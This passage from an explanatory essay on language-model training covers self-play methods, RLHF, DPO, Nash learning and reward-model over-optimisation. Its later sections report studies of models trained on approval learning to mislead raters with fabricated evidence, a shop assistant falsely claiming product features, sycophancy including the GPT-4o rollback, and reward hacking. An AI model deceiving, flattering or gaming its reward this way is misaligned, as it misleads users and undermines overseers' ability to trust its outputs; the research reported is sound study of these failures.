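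Others replied that the limit on improvement need not be low. Spotting an error is often easier than avoiding it, so a model could plant mistakes in valid arguments, practise finding them, and train on the successful corrections. One participant added that evolution had produced human intelligence from nothing. But in evolution, whether an organism left descendants did not depend on any organism's opinion.

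Later work has weakened the claim that gains end after a few rounds. When rules determine the reward, as in *DAPO* and *SPIRAL*, models keep improving over hundreds of steps. The "Zero" part of the argument has held up better, since these methods all start from models already trained on human text.

### Playing against the training data

One way to restore a contest is to choose the winner in advance. Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, needs a set of prompts with good responses. In each round, the current model writes its own response $y'$ to a prompt $x$. The next version then learns to tell $y'$ from the response $y$ in the data, by minimising

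$$\ell\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right),\qquad \ell(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$$

Here $p_{\theta_t}$ is the current model, $p_\theta$ is the new one, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the change. The loss falls when the new model makes the response from the data more probable, and its predecessor's response less probable, than the predecessor did. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal round ends at

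$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This has the same form as the solution with a KL penalty, with $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$ as the reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. With $\lambda=1$, one perfect round would reproduce the data distribution. Once the model matches that distribution, the ratio is 1 and further rounds don't change the model.

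SPIN raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts. The first round added 2.66 points, the second added 1.32, and later rounds added progressively less. Further ordinary training on the full original dataset had added less than one point, so SPIN got more out of data the model had already seen.

The responses in this "human-annotated" data came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. Part of the gain may therefore come from imitating a stronger language model. Chen and colleagues write that a fixed target distribution limits how well the model can perform.

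In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that SPIN's scores peaked at iteration 2 and then declined. They attribute this to SPIN's loss. When the model's response is identical to the one in the data, the loss's two terms cancel and it equals $\log 2$ whatever the parameters are, so it provides no gradient. *SPACE* instead scores real and generated responses separately, which kept training stable, but it still converges to the data, as an ordinary target would.

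### Games played in words

Other researchers had language models play games whose rules let software compute the result. Liao and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players discuss how to divide a set of items. They changed the objective to make the game fully cooperative, strictly competitive or something in between. After each round, they filtered the dialogues by score and trained the model to imitate the ones they kept.

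Scores in self-play rose to between 14 and 17 times their starting level, and scores with human partners rose to between 2.5 and 6 times. Ratios that large imply very low starting scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to complete a valid deal. The smaller gain with people suggests that the models partly adapted to their own copies. Training worked for the cooperative version as well as the competitive one, which suggests that language models can learn from games that aren't zero-sum, as long as the rules produce a score.

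In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on games would improve it at other tasks. One model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. On each turn, the model wrote out its reasoning and then a move. It received a reward of 1, 0 or −1 only at the end of the game.

The same model plays both sides of every game, so its average reward over the two sides is always zero. But the sides do not have equal chances, since moving first helps in noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average reward for each role in each game and subtract it from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its mathematics score fell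 from 35% to 12%.

With the correction, 400 training steps raised the small model Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0 to 44.5. None of the benchmarks appeared in training. Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger Qwen model raised the average only to 39.7.

The experiment also tested the value of an equal opponent. In self-play, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against a slightly earlier version of itself at three points in training. Against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 37.5% to 62.5%, but its benchmark gains were smaller than in self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit a static opponent. The smaller benchmark gains are better evidence for this than the win rate. The win rate alone doesn't show it, because the result of a game with a 62.5% chance of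 winning still carries 0.95 bits of information. Training against random opponents collapsed, so easy wins were not enough.

A shortage of games limits this approach, and *SPIRAL* used three. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more. One model writes the rules of a new game, and another turns them into code inside a fixed template. The template assigns the rewards and controls which information each player sees, so the generated code can't change either. A third model, from a different family, then programs the game again from the written rules alone. Software plays both versions with the same moves and random numbers, and the game fails the check if any outcome differs. This process produced 26 new games.

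The student first imitates the written play of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and then plays against itself. Each of the hundreds of game variants comes up only a few times, so a running average per game is unreliable. Li and colleagues instead subtract a baseline that combines two estimates: the average result for that game and role in the current batch, and a prediction fitted to all the games so far. In the main runs the two have equal weight, so a batch average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3.

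The table shows average accuracy on 13 reasoning benchmarks. The "other reasoning" column is a control in which the student imitates the same large model on ordinary logic and mathematics problems, with the same number of tokens.

| Student model | Start | Imitation: other reasoning | Imitation: games | Imitation: games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
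| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement, between 4.8 and 17 points, comes from the first stage, in which the model imitates a stronger model's play. Self-play adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Games were not essential to the first stage, since ordinary problems did nearly as well on three models and clearly better on the fourth. But the ordinary problems came from eight datasets with known answers, and the games needed no such datasets.

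### New skill or better use of old skill

A higher benchmark score after playing poker could mean that the model learned to reason in a new way, or that it now makes better use of what it had already learned from text.

Several results suggest that the games help a model make better use of what it already knows. In *SPIRAL*, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 9.5 points on graduate-level science questions and 11.3 on a test that covers many academic subjects. Games such as noughts and crosses cannot have taught the facts that these questions require. Models that had already been through further training gained much less: 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. This is consistent with the games mainly drawing out careful reasoning that other training also draws out.

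In *GAMESMITH*, training on about 1,000 recorded games was enough to reach a score of 62.3, and adding more games barely raised it. This looks more like the model changing a habit than slowly learning a skill. Li and colleagues also trained on the games with the reasoning removed, and the average score fell from 45.5 to 28.8. This rules out answer format as the explanation for the gains but does not show that the reasoning was new to the model.

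Liu and colleagues argue for a more specific kind of transfer. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with habits carrying over from games to mathematics, but dividing a problem into cases is common in mathematical writing, and the model's training data surely included examples of it before the model played any poker.

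Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts, can separate the two explanations better. If training only makes the answers a model already gives most often more likely, accuracy on one attempt can rise while pass@32 hardly changes. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that a model's pass@32 on a set of very hard mathematics problems rose from 16% to 36% after training on logic puzzles and no mathematics.

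That is the best evidence here that training can do more than make a model's already favoured answers more likely, though the training used puzzles instead of contests and included worked examples as well as rewards. It does not prove that the model learned a new skill. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 3% chance of success within 32 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in 20, the chance becomes 81%. The model could already solve the problem before training, but 32 attempts would usually have missed it. *SPIRAL* and *GAMESMITH* mainly report accuracy averaged over single attempts, which cannot distinguish a new skill from an existing one used more often.

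### Models that set problems for each other

In 1535 the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each left thirty problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia solved all of his, while Fior solved none. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned this format into a benchmark for language models. It ranks models and does not train them, but it shows which parts of a contest can carry over to text.

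Each of 19 models wrote 30 mathematics problems with answers and tried to solve everyone else's. After the exclusion of 11 faulty problems, this gave 10,062 attempts. Xu and colleagues then estimated an ability $s_m$ for each model and a difficulty $d_p$ for each problem, using

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ solves problem } p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_m-d_p)}}$$

On the rating scale, a model rated 400 points above a problem solves it about 91% of the time. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of the problems it writes, and its overall rating weights writing and solving equally.

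GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall because it wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved only 62.9% of the time. Of the problems the two newest models wrote, 27.6% stumped at least one of the three previously best solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems other models wrote. The problems improve as the models do, much as AlphaZero's opponent improved along with AlphaZero. The parallel is far from perfect, because 39% of the problems were solved by every solver and so can't be used to rank them.

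The weaker part is deciding which models solved which problems. Software compares each solution with the problem author's answer, and if any solver disagrees, GPT-5.4, which is also a contestant, decides whether the problem is valid and which answer is correct. When Xu and colleagues repeated this step on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant, the two models agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and they chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems both kept.

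Such agreement is some evidence against favouritism, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make. If every solver repeats an author's error, nothing triggers the check. In the contest between Tartaglia and Fior, mistakes were easier to catch because Fior's problems led to cubic equations, and anyone can check a solution to one by substituting it back. Contests between models also supply hard questions, but when the answers can't be checked this way, the result again depends on a model's judgement. Training in which one copy of a model sets problems for another has the same problem.

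David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, has left DeepMind to pursue reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence by having systems learn from their own experience. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Three of its new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn reports no experimental results and does not say where the reward would come from outside games.

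## Preferences between outputs

People can judge which output is better even when no rule can be used to decide. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one, and training makes outputs like the preferred ones more probable. Karpathy criticized this method with his Go thought experiment. RLHF did turn models that merely continue text into assistants that follow instructions, so the choices clearly carry information. But they only show what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer.

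### Why people compare

People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A backflip is hard to demonstrate by steering the robot's joints, and it is unclear what formula would reward one. So a person spent about an hour watching pairs of one- or two-second clips and picking the better clip in each pair. Christiano and colleagues asked for choices instead of numerical scores because people found choices easier in some tasks, and the choices were just as useful for learning.

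In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 64,832 comparisons between summaries to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Judges preferred the model's summaries to those written by the posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the posters' summaries. Training on comparisons can therefore produce better summaries than the written examples. Some of the gain came from length, however. For a larger model trained the same way, controlling for length lowered the preference rate by about five points, to 65%.

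*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) extended the method to general requests, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but many of them can be inferred from the others. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent comparisons. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

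Raters agree with one another much more often than they would by chance, but far from always. Stiennon and colleagues report that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and that the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%. If all pairs were equally hard, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater departs from the common judgement about 16% of the time. One choice would then provide about 0.36 bits of information about that judgement, compared with one bit if raters always agreed.

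Some of that disagreement reflects real differences in taste, but some of it may not reflect preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot when asked about values. After removing the most inconsistent raters from their data, they found that the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

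### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score $r$ and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

*MathDuels* uses the same formula to compare a model's ability with a problem's difficulty. If A has a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and a rater should prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss for one comparison is

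$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where $w$ is the output the rater chose and $l$ the one the rater rejected. If the rater picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is 1.31. The gradient on A's score is $0.73-1=-0.27$ in the first case and 0.73 in the second, which is exactly the pattern of next-token prediction with a vocabulary of two. So the procedure has a target after all, and the target is the rater's choice.

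Ouyang and colleagues used this loss to fit a reward model, which then scored outputs that nobody had read.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give a preference probability of 0.73, as do −8.8 and −9.8. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set the level by shifting their scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

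A comparison between two answers can't show that both are wrong. Suppose a tomato plant has a virus, but one answer attributes its symptoms to overwatering and the other to a lack of nitrogen. The rater picks one, and the loss is the same as if both answers were excellent and one was slightly better. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equal, but two equally bad clips then get the same label as two equally good ones. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score overall quality from 1 to 7 and flag invented facts, but the reward model's loss uses only the rankings. Adding a third answer that correctly identifies the virus would let the rater rank both wrong answers below it, but a person or a model would have to produce that answer.

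### Direct preference optimisation

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it takes two stages. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do it in one, by reading the closed-form solution with a KL penalty backwards. That solution gives the best policy for a known reward. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

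$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for all outputs to one prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. The remaining term acts as a score for each output. With the policy being trained in place of $\pi^*$, and leaving the prompt out of the notation, it is

$$s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

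Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

SPIN also uses this loss, but the winner is always the response in the data rather than the one a rater prefers.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the need to sample new outputs during training, but keeps the same pairs, reference model and Bradley–Terry assumption. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat the two-stage method on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the preferred output becomes less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability drops by a larger factor.

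By this formula, either method can greatly exaggerate a mild preference when $\beta$ is small. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, the score difference is about 1. With $\beta=0.1$, fitting that difference multiplies the model's odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that initially gave A and B equally often would then almost never give B, even though 27% of raters preferred it. With $\beta=1$, the odds are multiplied by only about 2.7.

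### When no score fits

Imagine three essays on whether cities should charge drivers, and three equally large groups of readers:

| Readers | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Even when every reader is consistent, two thirds of them can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because they would have to satisfy $r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A$. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three outputs the same score and predicts a tie in every pairing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls the inability to represent such cycles a decisive disadvantage of score-based models.

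Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the scores. They fit a preference model, which takes two outputs at once and returns the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

where $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that an output from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which is a Nash equilibrium. For the three essays, the solution is to write each a third of the time. That policy wins exactly half its comparisons against A, B, C or any mixture of them.

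In training, the current policy generates one output and an opponent generates another. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the initial policy. The reward is the preference model's probability that the current policy's output is preferred to the opponent's.

The equilibrium also changes more smoothly. If group 1 grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, Bradley–Terry gives A a slightly higher score than the rest, and a policy that maximises the score writes only A. If group 3 is the slightly larger one, the same policy writes only C. The equilibrium hardly moves, going in the first case from a third each to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos and colleagues work through a similar example and consider the mixture a better match for a divided population. I doubt every user would agree, but the mixture is at least less arbitrary than a policy whose output depends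 on which group is one percentage point larger.

Of the five premises that make self-play work in Go, this approach satisfies the zero-sum structure, which guarantees a solution, and provides an opponent of similar strength. But the result still depends on opinion and is not guaranteed to match the goal. The winner depends on the preference model, so if that model favours a confident wrong answer, the equilibrium will favour it too. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using another language model to pick the winners. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later found that a simple form of this self-play may be unstable, and added a correction to stabilise it.

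### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure the gap between preferred and correct outputs, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose tasks with known answers, hid those answers from the raters, and trained models on rewards meant to resemble human approval. In one task, the model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

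Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
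| Questions, reward fitted to this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, so raters in the second row ended up doing worse than chance. They put in as much effort after the models were trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests.

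These figures are now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim, though they accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The table is therefore decent evidence that a model can persuade hurried people to accept wrong answers, but it is not a good guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that does this.

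Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a larger effect in a simulated shop. An assistant had information about three products, while the shopper could see only their prices. Training rewarded the assistant for the shopper's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information on whether the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it made the same claim in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had mostly kept track of the facts but had stopped reporting them.

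The shop setting rewards deception unusually strongly because shoppers give their ratings before they can discover it. Ratings collected after delivery would reflect what the shoppers had found out. The result is therefore better evidence about the timing of feedback than about human judgement in general.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are mistaken, is the most thoroughly studied case in which approval differs from truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses the user's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. If the starting model endorses the mistake in 20% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy endorses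 it in 65%.

Preference training can make a model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others, because reward models score agreement with a user's wrong answer above correction only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy, and the increase grew with the number of replies. On the other prompts, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.

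They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false claim. They prove that, with the right size of penalty, this is the smallest change that stops sycophancy from growing. But the penalty can be applied only when someone already knows that the user's claim is false, so it can't be used on questions without a known answer.

Studies of users broadly confirm that people reward agreement, within limits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) rated a heavily sycophantic assistant higher for respect than an objective one (4.47 versus 3.66), but rated the ordinary assistant highest for satisfaction and trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*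 (2026) found that ratings rose as responses went from critical to mildly affirming, then fell once the flattery became heavy. If this pattern is general, training on ratings would favour the amount of agreement that people don't notice as flattery.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

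The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the positive numbers. OpenAI called this the wrong decision. Its early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. Those ratings do fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that feedback is more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the reply, because that person may believe a mistake in the prompt.

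### Better-equipped raters

One fair objection is that the raters worked under poor conditions. Wen and colleagues gave them three minutes for a long passage, and their error rate was above 40% even before the model was trained for human approval. The correct answers in that dataset also came from people who had no time limit. More time and better tools should therefore prevent some of the errors.

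Experiments support this. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that, on timed questions from the same dataset, people alone were 49% accurate and the best model was 66% accurate. People who could consult a model did clearly better than either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models to point out errors to raters. These critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". They also invented bugs, though there were fewer of these when a person worked with the critic.

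Raters' accuracy depends on the kind of help they get as well as the amount. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. A majority vote of raters was right 80.6% of the time, and an AI checker was right 87.7% of the time. Sending only the checker's least confident cases to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When they also saw the checker's verdict and confidence, they relied on the checker too much.

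The evidence helped raters at first, but as they improved with practice it stopped making a difference, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Fact-checking is also an easy task to help with, because somebody has usually written the relevant fact down. A rater judging a new proof or a forecast cannot look up the answer and needs a different kind of help, such as a debate between two models.

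## Reward models and what happens when they are optimised

A reinforcement learning run needs a score for every rollout, and people can't supply that many. *DAPO* samples 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 outputs per batch. At one minute per judgement, a person would need 137 hours to score one batch, and a run has hundreds of batches. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit a reward model to them and use it to score the rollouts. This works well up to a point, after which the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

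### Turning a language model into a scorer

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model. In its last step, a language model turns a list of numbers $h$, which represents the text so far, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this step with one that produces a single number:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the list at the last token of the answer, so it reflects the prompt and the whole answer. $w$ is a list of weights, initially random. Training adjusts $w$, and usually all the copied parameters too, to reduce the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons.

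Part of a reward model's ability comes from the language model it is built on, not from the comparisons it is trained on. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probably because that Qwen model is itself good at mathematics.

Developers then usually freeze the reward model and use its scores as rewards in a method such as GRPO, often with a KL penalty.

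### Accurate near the data, unreliable elsewhere

The comparisons used to train a reward model cover outputs that an earlier model tended to write, but training changes what the policy writes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. When scoring these outputs, the reward model can rely mostly on surface features that used to accompany quality.

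Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, showed that reward models trained on the same comparisons can disagree often about new outputs. They trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest versions averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two of these models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when picking the best of 16 new summaries.

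A small example shows how a rare error can take over. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a gardening question. Ordinary answers make up 90% and have a true quality of 0.5. Good answers make up 9.9% and have a quality of 1. The remaining 0.1% are long bulleted lists that never address the question, with a quality of 0. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the lists 1.5, because well-organised answers tended to win in its training data. The exact solution with a KL penalty, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, then gives:

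| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Lists | Average score | Average true quality | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 84.4% | 15.3% | 0.3% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 39.9% | 53.5% | 6.6% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 1.28 | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.50 | 0.00 | 6.9 |

(A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

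Given two answers of different kinds from the starting model, this scorer would pick the better one 99% of the time. Mild optimisation against it also works, replacing ordinary answers with good ones. At $\beta=0.1$, however, the average score has more than doubled, but the answers are worse than the starting model's.

A short run may never get that far, because a group of 16 rollouts from the starting model contains a list only 1.6% of the time. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, errors on sufficiently improbable outputs barely affect a run of fixed length. The probability threshold in their proof shrinks exponentially with the length of the run, so the guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on.

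### The first measurement

People would have to judge an enormous number of outputs to trace this rise and fall precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

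They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. The other method was PPO, an older relative of GRPO. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ the damage that builds up with distance, and both have different values for the two methods. The peak, where the derivative is zero, is at $d=a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Halving $b$ in the best-of-$n$ formula doubles both the distance to the peak and its height.

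Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them. They did test one prediction, by settling on the best-of-$n$ formula with data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then running the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$, where the formula held. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly depended on reward model size, so a larger reward model helped mainly by reducing and delaying the damage. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger policy gained less from the training, and its gold score peaked at almost the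 same distance as a smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to outputs outside the scorer's training data, where a pattern such as "longer answers are better" stops being true, because random noise in the scores would not produce a decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the score is real on average, so true quality grows more slowly than the score but never declines.

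The curves can't include the mistakes people make when they compare outputs, because the gold model is correct by definition in this design.

### How far to go with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Every possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Developers have $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by at most $K$ nats. However they use the data, the gain in average true reward satisfies

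$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Both the distance the policy can move and the amount of comparison data limit how much it can improve. The best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average, and always choosing it moves the policy by about $\log m$ nats. A policy that can move $K$ nats therefore gains at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ over the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and give no information about other responses. The policy therefore can't reliably do better than the best of those $2pM$.

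$K$ should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$. In the most generous case, $p=1$, the two limits meet at 11.0 nats for 30,000 comparisons and at 13.3 nats for 300,000, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 10%.

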